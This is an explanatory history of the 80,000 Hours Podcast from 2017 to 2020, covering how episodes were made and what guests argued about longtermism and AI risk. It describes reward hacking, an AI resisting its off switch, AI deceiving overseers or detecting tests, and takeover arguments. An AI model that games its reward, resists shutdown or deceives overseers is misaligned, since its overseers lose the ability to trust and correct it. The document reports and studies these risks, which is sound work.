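# The 80,000 Hours Podcast under Robert Wiblin, 2017 to 2020

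## How the podcast began and how its interviews were made

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a long-form interview show about large global problems and what people can do about them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours launched it in mid-2017, with its director of research, Robert Wiblin, as the main host. By November 2020 the show had reached episode 87, according to the podcast directory podm8, and its guests had included moral philosophers, economists, pandemic specialists and AI researchers.

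80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical working life, is a nonprofit that has researched and advised on careers since 2011. It is part of effective altruism, a movement and research programme concerned with how to do the most good with a given amount of time and money. Its staff also lean towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists tend to worry most about existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

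80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) describes how staff turned these ideas into advice. They agreed on a list of priority paths, the types of career they recommended most strongly, such as AI safety research or policy work on biological risks. They published the case for each path and explained who might suit it. Then they invited readers to apply for coaching, picked the applicants they thought they could help most, and introduced them to people in the field. The charity measured its success by counting plan changes, cases where someone reported switching career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff scored each change 0.1, 1 or 10 by its size and expected impact, and in 2017 they added scores of 100 and 1,000 for a handful they thought far more valuable.

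80,000 Hours used the podcast, alongside its written guides, to argue for its priority paths. Ten of the 15 episodes released in 2017 dealt with the top paths.

### Publishing the recordings

80,000 Hours released a 2021 interview in which Wiblin and his producer, Keiran Harris, discuss how they make the show. In it, Wiblin says he started the podcast mainly out of laziness. The charity had chosen five or ten problems it thought most pressing and wanted to know how a reader might work on them. People already in those fields had the useful knowledge, so Wiblin kept interviewing them and condensing what they said into articles. The condensing was slow, and he was already having the conversations, so he started putting the audio online.

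The first numbered episode fits that story. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) interviewed a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had just put together a written guide to careers in AI policy. Wiblin wanted to ask the questions he still had after the guide was finished, and he told any listener who felt lost to read the articles first. The episode's web page has only a few paragraphs of introduction and the transcript. Some of the questions are about careers, such as how hard it is to get a job at a company like DeepMind.

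That episode came out on 6 June 2017, and the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours Podcast* topic page also dates the first episode to June. The feed includes an introduction dated 1 May 2017, but 80,000 Hours evidently recorded it years later. It describes what the show has been doing "since 2017" and recommends ten episodes from the archive, including a staff conversation released in September 2020.

Harris joined about 14 episodes in, which puts his start near the end of 2017. A former professional poker player with no audio experience, he was copy-editing for the charity when its chief executive, Benjamin Todd, asked whether he would like to help Wiblin. Harris and Wiblin soon became what Harris calls a two-person organisation within the organisation.

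### How an episode came together

Wiblin and Harris described their method in 2021, after it had changed a good deal. In the first months, Wiblin worked alone with a digital recorder and tried to get as much information out of people as he could. Polished transcripts full of links, an audio engineer and long back-and-forth with guests came later, though Harris does not say exactly when.

Making an episode began with choosing the guest, which Harris thinks matters more than everything else put together. Editing can fix an episode that runs too long or has a dull section, but not one with the wrong guest. Each quarter he and Wiblin planned which subjects to cover. They were wary of topical subjects because they wanted episodes to be worth hearing several years later, though they made an exception for COVID-19. They mostly avoided politicians and the heads of large institutions, who have to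 keep too many people happy to speak freely for three hours, so Wiblin would note their names and wait for them to retire.

Wiblin then prepared by reading the guest's work and looking for questions that other interviewers had not asked. The team often ended up with five to ten pages of unused questions. If a guest had a standard talk, Harris sometimes put a recording of it at the start of the episode so that the conversation could begin where the talk left off. In his first interviews, Wiblin asked questions that he badly wanted answered but that no one could realistically answer. Later he spent more time working out what the guest actually knew. Fairly early on, the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on EconLog after his own appearance, ranked the interviews among the most "in-depth and well-prepared" in the world of ideas.

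Recording took hours, and occasionally days. Some two-hour episodes came from 10 to 14 hours of tape. Harris asked guests to stop every couple of minutes and let Wiblin say something, even if it was only "that's interesting", because academics drift into lecturing. Wiblin tried to get guests to put their notes away, because he found that people's voices go flat as soon as they start reading.

Guests had unusual control over their interviews. They could see the questions beforehand and strike out any they disliked. Afterwards they received a transcript and could cut whatever they wanted or re-record answers. Wiblin and Harris described this as settled practice in 2021, but it may not go back to the first episodes.

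An engineer, Ben Cordell, first edited out filler words and false starts, which Harris had done himself in the early days. Harris then removed unproductive questions and moved the liveliest section to the front, even if it came from the third hour. Because of this reordering, he disliked guests saying "as we were talking about earlier". A colleague prepared the transcript and the links.

Most episodes ended with a discussion, up to half an hour long, of what someone should do about the problem, including which jobs to look for and which research questions to take up. Wiblin thought the real audience for this part might be six people. A commercial show would probably drop it, but philanthropists funded the podcast, so he could keep it even if everyone else stopped listening.

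### The case for length

When listeners complained about the length of the show, Wiblin answered with an economic argument. Reading a guest's book, finding a date and setting up a microphone take the same effort whether the conversation lasts 20 minutes or four hours. If, to use invented numbers, this preparation takes 20 hours and each hour of tape takes another five to record and edit, a one-hour interview takes 25 hours of work and a four-hour interview takes 40, or ten per hour of audio.

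Wiblin thinks the fourth hour of an interview is often the best. A guest who is promoting a book has an hour of practised material and has to think once it runs out. *Some reasons why Rob thinks long (e.g., 2-6 hour) interviews*, a listener's summary of his views from memory, adds that an expert always has to cover the basics of an idea and, given time, will get to the main counterarguments. Three one-hour interviews go over that ground three times, while one three-hour interview covers it once and has time left for the replies to the counterarguments. Specialists often discuss these replies among themselves and never write them down.

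Wiblin was arguing for long interviews within the show's first years. When he appeared on the podcast *Love Your Work* in 2019, he insisted on a conversation much longer than its usual hour. 80,000 Hours offered to cover the extra production costs, according to the notes to the episode, "80,000 Hours to Change the World."

This calculation is weak in one respect, because it counts the producers' time but not the audience's. An extra hour of interview takes an hour from every listener, and some wrote in to ask for a 30-minute show. Wiblin admits that a host with no time limit feels less pressure to ask the best question. But he has also published listening data that supports long episodes. Two-thirds as many people were listening between three and a half and four hours in as between 30 minutes and one hour, and long episodes drew as many initial plays as short ones. The first figure slightly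 overstates how well the show kept its audience, since it leaves out people who stopped within the first half hour, but it is still good evidence that some listeners want four-hour episodes.

### Soft on guests

Wiblin concedes that letting guests veto questions and delete answers makes for a "very softball" interview, but he defends the format. In his view, journalists treat the adversarial interview as the serious kind, yet it often produces very little because people who fear a hostile quotation say as little as they can. Harris argues that a frank answer might make the interview 15 per cent better, while a clumsy one could be a disaster for the guest, so a sensible guest plays safe. Guests who can cut answers later no longer have that reason for caution. The approach also depends on choosing people who are worth understanding. Wiblin wanted listeners to see a problem as someone who had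 worked on it for years sees it, and he thought that took time and a guest who did not feel threatened.

This seems right for a scientist explaining a research programme, but it is less convincing for people with power. Wiblin grants that there is good reason to ask them hard questions sometimes, but argues that even Joe Biden might reveal more under the podcast's rules, since a trained politician will dodge a hostile question anyway. That may be true, but a politician who can delete an answer has not been held to account for it, and the audience never learns what was removed.

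The problem could also arise with guests who had ties to 80,000 Hours. The guest on episode 21, in early 2018, was Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had supplied half of the money 80,000 Hours raised in its 2017 funding drive. There is no sign that Karnofsky had anything awkward removed, and the guests' right to cut material may not have existed in that form so early, but listeners could not have known whether anything had been cut.

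Wiblin warned that guests come across as more impressive than they are, because the team chose the topic each guest knew best and edited out mistakes. His way of disagreeing added to this effect. He would raise an objection, let the guest reply, and move on, because he had found that pressing further mostly produced the same answer. He left listeners to judge for themselves, though he knew that some took his silence for agreement.

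In July 2020 a listener asked the show to hold a debate between two experts. The listener thought the hosts challenged their guests well, but that a host playing the other side was a poor substitute for someone who believed it. Harris replied that the team would like to experiment. A year later the show still had not held a debate. In a 2021 interview that 80,000 Hours released, Wiblin blamed "a degree of cowardice" on his part, saying he found it awkward to disagree with someone in front of a large audience. He also regretted having so few guests who were sceptical of markets. As an economist he seldom found their arguments persuasive, so he had trouble thinking of whom to invite. This is a drawback of having the host pick guests whose views seem worth explaining, since his own sense of what is plausible determines which views get a three-hour interview.

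### The philosophy behind the choice of topics

Three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Will MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, did much to explain why a careers show would spend hours on nuclear winter or advanced AI. Interviews with all three are among the ten episodes that 80,000 Hours later told newcomers to hear first.

Ord's episode, number 6, came out in 2017, and its title makes the largest claim of the three, that the long-term future of humanity matters more than anything else. Most people who give to charity accept that a life counts the same wherever someone lives, and Harris presents longtermism as extending this impartiality to people who live at different times. If humanity survives, future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. If the future holds ten trillion lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten million lives in expectation, more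 than almost any project that helps only the present. The main objection is that people who never come to exist lose nothing, so failing to create them wrongs nobody. A separate worry is that the future might be bad. Wiblin was unsure whether today's world contains more good than suffering once he counted farmed and wild animals. He expected the future to be better, reasoning that people have strong motives to create good experiences and few to create misery, but he acknowledged that conflict and threats could change that.

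MacAskill's episode, number 17, followed in January 2018. Its title was a prediction that our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters. Whole societies once accepted slavery as common sense, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to have no comparable blind spot. One response is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by dividing your confidence among several moral theories and weighing an act by how much is at stake under each theory and how likely that theory is to be true. Someone who thinks it only 20 per cent likely that a chicken's suffering matters greatly may still have good reason to avoid factory-farmed meat, since giving it up is a small sacrifice if the theory is false. The same reasoning favours keeping humanity's options open, because extinction would end any chance of correcting our mistakes. But moral theories share no common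 scale, so there is no agreed way to compare a broken promise under one theory with lost happiness under another. If someone forces a scale on them, the theory with the highest stakes can determine the answer however unlikely it is.

Greaves's episode, number 46, discussed moral cluelessness, which threatens the whole effort to work out how to do the most good. Giving a family a bed net has a foreseeable benefit, but it also changes who is born, where people live and what they do for centuries, and those effects may well outweigh the intended one. Some of this uncertainty cancels out, because there is no more reason to expect a distant disaster from acting than from not acting. The problem is harder when there are real arguments on both sides. For example, saving lives might raise or lower a country's later population, and either change might be good or bad, with no obvious way to weigh these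 possibilities. This is part of the case for global priorities research, in which philosophers and economists study which problems deserve resources first. The episode also covered doing this research inside universities. A critic can answer that everyone has to act on a best guess anyway, and that more research may just turn up more considerations on each side.

Cluelessness is also a problem for Ord's argument. If nobody can predict what a bed net will do over a century, it is fair to ask why anyone should trust a plan to improve the next million years. Longtermists usually reply that extinction is a special case because its effect on the far future, that there would be no people in it, is about as predictable as anything can be. Wiblin did not treat the matter as closed, and the two guest appearances he reposted in 80,000 Hours' *Rob Wiblin on plastic straws, nicotine, doping* (2019) discussed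 whether changing the long term is really possible.

Greaves returned in October 2020 to discuss strong longtermism and Pascal's mugging, the puzzle of whether a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should override everything else. The EA Forum page for that episode credits Arden Koehler, one of Wiblin's colleagues, ahead of Wiblin. Koehler had already co-hosted the interviews with the philosophers David Chalmers and Peter Singer in December 2019, and Ord's second appearance in March 2020. Howie Lempel, another colleague, also hosted in 2020. Wiblin was the main host throughout these years, but Koehler partly or mainly led some of the show's most philosophical conversations.

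## What AI researchers argued on the show, 2017 and 2018

In July 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab with about 55 staff, and its safety team was two people, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Both discussed AI alignment on the podcast, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Amodei wanted to study it in the flawed systems that already existed, while Christiano wanted a method that would still work once AI was much smarter than the people supervising it. Between their episodes, the political scientist Allan Dafoe discussed what states might do to one another to get ahead in AI.

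### Amodei on problems that researchers can test now

In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) asked about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that Amodei wrote with researchers at OpenAI, Google and Stanford. Amodei had discussed it that year on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, and Wiblin sent listeners there for more detail.

The paper describes five ways that a machine learning system can cause harm its designers never intended. In reward hacking, the system finds a way to score well without doing what anyone wanted. Negative side effects can occur when the system's goal covers a few things and it damages others that nobody thought to mention. People may have time to check only a fraction of what the system does, a problem Amodei called scalable supervision. Distributional shift happens when the system meets conditions unlike those in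 its training, as when a speech recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American voices does terribly with a British or Indian accent. The fifth problem, safe exploration, is that a system that learns by trial and error has to avoid trying anything irreversible. Amodei did not get to it, but Jan Leike of DeepMind, the London AI lab, described it on the show the following March.

Amodei explained reward hacking with a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted an AI to finish a few laps as fast as possible, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The AI found a small lagoon full of targets that also made the boat go faster, so it circled there and never finished the race. This was the correct solution under the game's scoring. Amodei concluded that a scoring rule can look sensible and still lead to behaviour nobody would predict from reading it.

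Amodei preferred problems like this one because researchers could test their ideas about them. Earlier writing on AI safety had struck him as abstract and full of unstated assumptions, and he thought people easily fool themselves with long chains of untested reasoning. But researchers who studied current systems could spend years on faults that would not matter in AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks). So he looked for problems that already existed in a mild form and would probably persist in a severe one. For example, an AGI trained in a simulation might have the same kind of trouble in the real world that the speech recogniser had with accents. This approach could miss the most dangerous problems, which may appear only in powerful systems. Amodei expected such problems to exist, but he doubted that anyone could identify them yet.

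A few weeks before the interview, Amodei, Christiano, Leike and three colleagues had published a partial remedy for reward hacking, called learning from human preferences. A person watches two short clips of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and the AI learns to behave in ways the network scores highly. The person then compares clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. A person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is very hard to define in code, with a few hundred choices that took about half an hour. For some Atari games, the AI needed a few thousand choices over roughly ten million steps of play.

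Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* how training an AI with human feedback could still go wrong. Leike said that when people stopped giving feedback partway through training, the AI moved on to behaviour the predictor had never seen. The predictor kept producing confident scores anyway, and the AI learned strange behaviour that scored well. A fix for reward hacking had failed because of distributional shift, so researchers could not solve the five problems one at a time.

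Amodei took the danger from AGI seriously and saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity. But he disagreed with people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, who thought catastrophe was the default outcome. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that researchers would see how to make AGI safe as they got closer to building it. When Wiblin asked whether people were exaggerating the risk, Amodei compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which nobody calls a mistake when the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue.

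The comparison works because installing an alarm requires little sacrifice. Amodei said his research did not slow AI down and might even speed it up slightly, so in that sense it also required little sacrifice. His argument gives much less support to precautions that require a large sacrifice, such as delaying AGI. And anyone who shared MIRI's pessimism would hardly be reassured that safety research might bring AGI sooner.

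### Dafoe on states and races

Dafoe ran the Center for the Governance of AI, a group of about a dozen at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. AI governance is the study and practice of how states, companies and other institutions should steer AI. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, asked him what he would say to people who doubted that superhuman AI was coming soon. He answered that the AI of 2018 could destabilise the world even if the technology never improved and people only added more data, sensors and computing power.

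Dafoe gave nuclear deterrence as one example. Nuclear powers deter each other partly because none of them can destroy all of a rival's missiles in a surprise attack, and the missiles on submarines and mobile launchers are the hardest to find. He suggested that AI might find most of them by analyzing satellite images and undersea sensor data. A country that feared losing its missiles would have a reason to fire them early, and hypersonic weapons would leave it less time to decide.

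Dafoe also worried about trade. An AI company with more customers collects more data, which improves its product and attracts more customers. If a few companies dominate in this way, governments may give up on free trade and each protect a national champion, as they have done with oil, cars and aircraft. Dafoe thought China had already begun to do this by keeping American companies out. He presented all these dangers as possibilities rather than forecasts. He had listed many of them in a talk at Stanford that January, *Governing the AI Revolution* (Dafoe 2018).

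Dafoe thought that loose talk about AI could start an arms race. Vladimir Putin had made headlines by saying that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He said it while chatting with students on television about their science projects, and he added that Russia would share its AI with everyone, which got much less attention. Even a government that doubts AI is decisive may join a race if it believes that a rival thinks so and may take risks to win. Once developers fear coming second, they see time spent on safety testing as time lost. Dafoe quoted DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had warned of a race to the finish in which "safety gets cut".

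Dafoe wanted researchers to work out how AI was likely to develop and how hard it would be to make safe. He also wanted them to study how companies, governments and the public would pursue their interests in it, and what institutions they should build if they managed to cooperate. His group had been reading about the American proposals of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. Those plans relied on finding and controlling the steps in the nuclear fuel cycle that a country would take only if it wanted a bomb. AI has few such steps, because a system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one. The economic rewards of AI are also much larger.

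In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, released that October, Christiano also argued that a company that signs a safety agreement can hardly prove it is keeping its word without showing rivals enough of its research to copy it. He thought competition was the main reason that alignment was dangerous at all, and guessed that the problem would be perhaps a third as large if developers did not feel forced to hurry.

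### Christiano on supervising something smarter than you

Harris liked the first recording with Christiano so much that the team recorded another 90 minutes with him. In the show notes, Wiblin called the episode the top resource he would now recommend to people who wanted to help shape AI.

Learning from human preferences depends on a person who can tell good behaviour from bad, and Christiano asked what happens when nobody can. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that no human can follow. The supervisor can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up everything useful the AI could do that people do not understand.

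Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which makes the supervisor more capable along with the AI. It starts with a weak AI that a person can easily supervise. The person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the AI and combines the answers. Together they can answer questions that neither the person nor a single copy could. They then train a new version of the AI to answer the hard question by itself. On the show, Christiano mostly described them doing this by scoring the new version's attempts, but it could also learn by imitating the group's answers. Copies of the new version become the person's assistants, and the process repeats with harder questions.

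Suppose an AI can read only one page at a time, and a tenant wants to know whether her 100-page lease lets the landlord evict her early. She gives each page to a different copy of the AI and asks whether it mentions eviction. Four copies find relevant passages. She puts those passages on a single page and asks another copy whether together they allow early eviction. The copies have now jointly answered a question about the whole lease. Training on many answers like this produces a version that can read a whole lease at once. In the next round, she can give a hundred leases to a hundred copies of that version and ask whether the company that owns her building treats its tenants lawfully.

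Christiano imagined much smaller jumps, with a team of perhaps 20 copies supervising a version only very slightly smarter than they were, so that the team never fell behind. By the end of training, the person would have little left to do.

The team also has to make sure the new version will behave well in unfamiliar situations. One method is adversarial training, in which the supervisors invent situations designed to make the AI misbehave and train it on those. Critics at MIRI doubted this would be enough and pointed to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had more children, but it gave them a mix of drives that led to children in the conditions of the time, rather than the single goal of having children. People now often follow those drives to other ends. Similarly, an AI might do well throughout its training while having goals quite different from those its designers intended.

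Christiano replied that evolution was not aimed at preventing this. Humans were selected only in the environments where they happened to live, whereas engineers can search for the conditions under which an AI would go wrong. Engineers also only need an AI that helps people supervise and correct its successors, which may be easier than building one with perfect values and then letting it loose. This is a good answer to the claim that evolution proves the problem insoluble, but as Christiano acknowledged, it does not show that engineers will succeed. Tests in invented situations work only if the AI cannot tell them from real ones, and that may become harder to ensure as AI gets smarter.

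Other critics called the plan circular. They said that anyone who knew how to organise 20 AIs into a team that was smarter than any of them and still trustworthy would already have solved alignment. Christiano regarded this as an open question and wanted experiments on it. He sat on the board of Ought, a nonprofit that was studying whether groups of people could solve a hard problem when each person saw only a small piece of it. He thought there was a 50 to 60 per cent chance that his general outlook would look clearly better than MIRI's in hindsight, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that MIRI's would look clearly better.

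### Debate between AIs

Christiano, Amodei and their colleague Geoffrey Irving had also proposed training two AIs to win arguments against each other in front of a human judge. One AI proposes an action, the other attacks the proposal, and they reply to each other until the judge picks a winner.

Debate might let the judge assess a proposal that is too complicated to check directly. If a debate lasts six turns and each turn offers ten possible replies, for example, there are a million possible debates, and the judge hears only one. But the critic will choose the attack most likely to succeed, so if the proposal survives, the judge has some reason to think it would have survived the others too.

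All of this depends on honesty being the best way to win. Wiblin suggested that a liar might have the advantage, since there are many false claims to choose from and only one truth. Christiano replied that each AI argues for whatever it expects the judge to accept, so neither is assigned to lie. He admitted that both would still argue for rubbish if false claims were easier to defend. He described an intelligent judge who knows no calculus listening to two physicists disagree about a particle accelerator. He could imagine this working but called it "incredibly intimidating".

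Christiano hoped a good enough judge could work up from easy cases to harder ones. A short debate that ends in a simple question should be a little more reliable than a guess, and a longer debate can end in a question that a short one would settle. Consistent bias in the judge is a serious problem because the AIs would learn to exploit it, but random mistakes are not, since they average out over training. He expected amplification and debate to succeed or fail together, since both use AI to help people judge AI.

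### How fast AI would take off

Takeoff speed is how fast AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano said that people in AI safety mostly agreed that progress would be explosive once AI reached human level, but disagreed about the period before that. Many expected AI to have modest effects until it shot ahead within days, weeks or months. Christiano expected powerful AI that was still below human level to transform the economy first, perhaps two years before AI could do everything. He called this a slow takeoff, though he knew most people would find it very fast.

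Christiano's main argument came from the history of technology. People usually make a bad version of something before anyone makes a very good one. Early computers were slow, and early explosives were weak, unreliable and expensive. Sudden jumps mostly happen in things that nobody is trying to improve, such as the total number of books in the world, whereas companies work very hard to make AI more useful. He thought nuclear weapons were the strongest exception, but that there had been much better reasons to expect a jump there.

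Supporters of a fast takeoff often argued from human evolution, since humans built a civilisation and apes, with brains not so much smaller, never did. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for the ability to build one. If it had, less intelligent animals might have built a worse civilisation earlier. AI developers are aiming at reasoning and science, so he expected AI to become useful for research well before it matched people in general. Chess programs beat humans with far less computation than a human brain uses, and he thought a machine about as clever as a crow, but designed for science, might conceivably outdo human scientists.

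If he was right, the first company with human-level AI could not simply take over the world's computers, because weaker AIs would already have taken the easy ones. Developers could also learn from early mistakes, which would do limited damage because they would be making new decisions every day rather than a single one that could destroy the world. But safe AI would have to compete with other developers' AI at every kind of task, so its designers could not limit it to a few easy ones.

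Christiano was not very confident about any of this. He thought there was roughly a one in four chance that whoever first developed human-level AI would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, where others might say two in three. He worried most about speed. If AI improved every three months by the equivalent of doubling the size of an animal's brain, it might go from barely useful to decisive within months, without any sudden jump. He put the chance of AI making human labour obsolete at about 15 per cent within ten years and 35 per cent within twenty.

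### Guides to entering the field

Several of these interviews also gave practical advice. Miles Brundage's episode, the first of the series, covered careers in AI policy, and Leike later recommended Brundage's written guide because he thought governments needed people who understood machine learning. Amodei suggested that people considering technical work test their fit by building a model from a recent paper themselves and seeing how quickly they could get it to work. He thought anyone who hated doing this would probably hate the job. Even a 17-year-old could try it, he thought, with a graphics processor costing about $1,000.

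Leike disagreed with him on this. DeepMind employed engineers to do much of the building, so he told aspiring researchers to ask themselves whether they became obsessed with unsolved puzzles and could explain new ideas clearly. He recommended a PhD in machine learning to those who could do one.

That November, in *PhD or programming?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed two engineers who had left their PhDs. Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a machine learning programme at Stanford, prepared for about six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours contrasted this with the six years that a PhD might have taken. The comparison makes the route look quicker than it was, since Ziegler already knew enough to get into Stanford's programme. The other guest, Catherine Olsson, had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience and become a research engineer at Google Brain.

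### What became of these ideas

Learning from human preferences had the most obvious success. Companies adapted it to train chat models such as ChatGPT by having people compare written answers instead of clips of a robot. When Christiano appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023, Patel credited him with leading its invention. Dafoe moved into industry. When he returned to the show in 2025, he said that his team at Google DeepMind tested AI models for dangerous capabilities and planned how to manage the risks. The problem that amplification and debate were meant to address remains unsolved, as nobody has shown that either method can reliably supervise an AI much smarter than people.

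## The case for AI risk tested, and the pandemic, 2019 and 2020

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in plausible prose. The company released only a small version at first, because staff feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. At about the same time, three of its policy staff, Jack Clark, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, went on the podcast to discuss whether AI labs should keep publishing work that others could misuse. Brundage had been the guest on the show's first episode.

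Releasing a model in stages lets outsiders study how people misuse a small version before a larger one is available. But it also makes the lab's results harder for other researchers to check, and it achieves little if a rival can build a copy within months. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 during the year and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the delay helped, or that the model was never very dangerous.

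In 2020 the show released three long interviews about how badly AI could go wrong. The guests disagreed about how good the arguments for worrying were.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, who had argued in his 2017 episode for putting the long-term future first, returned in March 2020 to discuss his book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He estimated the chance at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, compared with about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change.

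These numbers are Ord's own degrees of belief, since nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes. Ord has explained the AI figure as a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of the future. His estimates already allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. He also warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the risk could be anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent for AI and from 1 to 10 per cent for engineered pandemics. Because these ranges overlap, his ranking of AI above pandemics is less secure than it appears from the two headline figures.

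Natural risks such as asteroids are easier to estimate, because humans have already survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping us out each century, the chance of surviving this long would be about two in a billion (0.99 to the power of 2,000). If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, which is roughly Ord's figure for all natural risks together, the chance would be about 82 per cent. No such record exists for AI or engineered viruses, so the reliability of those estimates depends on the arguments behind them.

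### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, thought the arguments were strong. He had published *Human Compatible*, a popular book about them, in October 2019. In his June 2020 interview with Wiblin, he said that AI researchers had been building the wrong kind of machine. They choose an objective, such as a score to maximise or an error to minimise, and build a machine to pursue it. If they choose a bad objective, the machine still pursues it, and a more capable machine does more damage.

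Russell's favourite example was a case of reward hacking, like Amodei's boat race. A researcher who wanted to evolve simulated runners rewarded speed, measured at the centre of mass, and got enormously tall trees that fell over. In a more serious example, Russell argued that a social media algorithm rewarded for clicks will learn to make people's views more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. He admitted that he had never seen the companies' code and was inferring what such an algorithm would do, so this was weaker evidence than he sometimes made it sound.

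According to Russell, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had told him that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine the wrong objective. Russell said he then asked about clicks, and LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using them because they were the wrong objective.

Russell proposed three principles for a different kind of machine. Its only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them mainly from what people do. He had just rewritten the opening chapters of his textbook to say this. The later chapters still taught the old methods because nobody had yet worked out the new ones.

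### The off-switch example

The principles matter most when someone wants to turn the machine off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine that is unsure what its owner wants might instead treat her reaching for the switch as useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turns this idea into a simple model. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell its owner what it plans to do and let her decide.

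Suppose a robot's action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4 on average. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks the owner first, and she knows whether the action is good or bad, she allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Asking is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7 on average. Because the robot's only goal is to benefit her, it leaves its off switch alone.

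The result weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If she answers wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth 7 − 10*e*. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth 6, which is still better than acting at once. At 30 per cent the two are equal, and above that the robot does better by acting without asking. With equal stakes like these, the robot should ask only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it simply acted.

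An overconfident robot gets this comparison wrong. Suppose it believes that the action is 95 per cent likely to be good, when the true figure is still 70 per cent. It expects 9 from acting at once and only 8.5 from asking the owner who errs 10 per cent of the time, so it acts without asking. On average it gets 4, when it could have had 6 by asking. If the owner never made mistakes, even this robot would ask her, because it would expect 9.5. Overconfidence therefore does harm when the owner can make mistakes, as all people can.

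Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the problem and pointed out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also proved that a robot with no doubt about its goal will defer only to a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise found that, when people are imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the machine to leave its switch alone. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much doubt will keep asking and be too inefficient to be useful.

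Even a perfectly rational owner may not be enough if the machine knows things she does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has some code for deleting files. The owner knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5 on the new system but −5 on the old one, which it crashes.

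If the AI always asks, the owner's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. In this example, the AI could instead tell her which code it has and let her decide. But a very capable AI may know far more than it can explain, and Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can sometimes make it best for the AI to defer less.

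On the show, Russell said that his principles did not guarantee safety. The usual theory treats a program as separate from the world it acts on, but a real machine could break that separation by persuading someone to rewire it. Wiblin asked how anyone could distinguish an AI that had stopped deceiving people from one that had become better at deceiving them. Russell thought nobody could from the outside, which was a reason to design the AI's internal workings properly.

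Wiblin had less success when he asked Russell how he was most likely to be wrong. Russell returned to the dangers of social media, and Wiblin pointed out that this was a reason to think Russell was right.

### Garfinkel on the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a more sceptical interview, which the show released in July 2020. Howie Lempel conducted it. Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*, told EA Forum readers that they had recorded it about a year earlier, so he was probably not responding to Russell's book. He had been making a case for measured scepticism since at least his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*

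Garfinkel examined arguments that came mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and from essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. The arguments are roughly as follows. At some point an AI will jump from modest ability to far beyond human ability, too fast for anyone to correct its faults. Intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, including one that people would find pointless or horrible. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so an AI whose goals were slightly wrong would have a reason to take control from people, and after the jump it would be able to do so.

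Garfinkel saw little reason to expect the jump. Stories about it tend to involve one extraordinary program appearing in a world that otherwise looks like today's. Like Christiano, he expected gradual improvement, with milder versions of the problem appearing first. An AI that helped design its successor would speed up progress, but computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without causing explosive progress.

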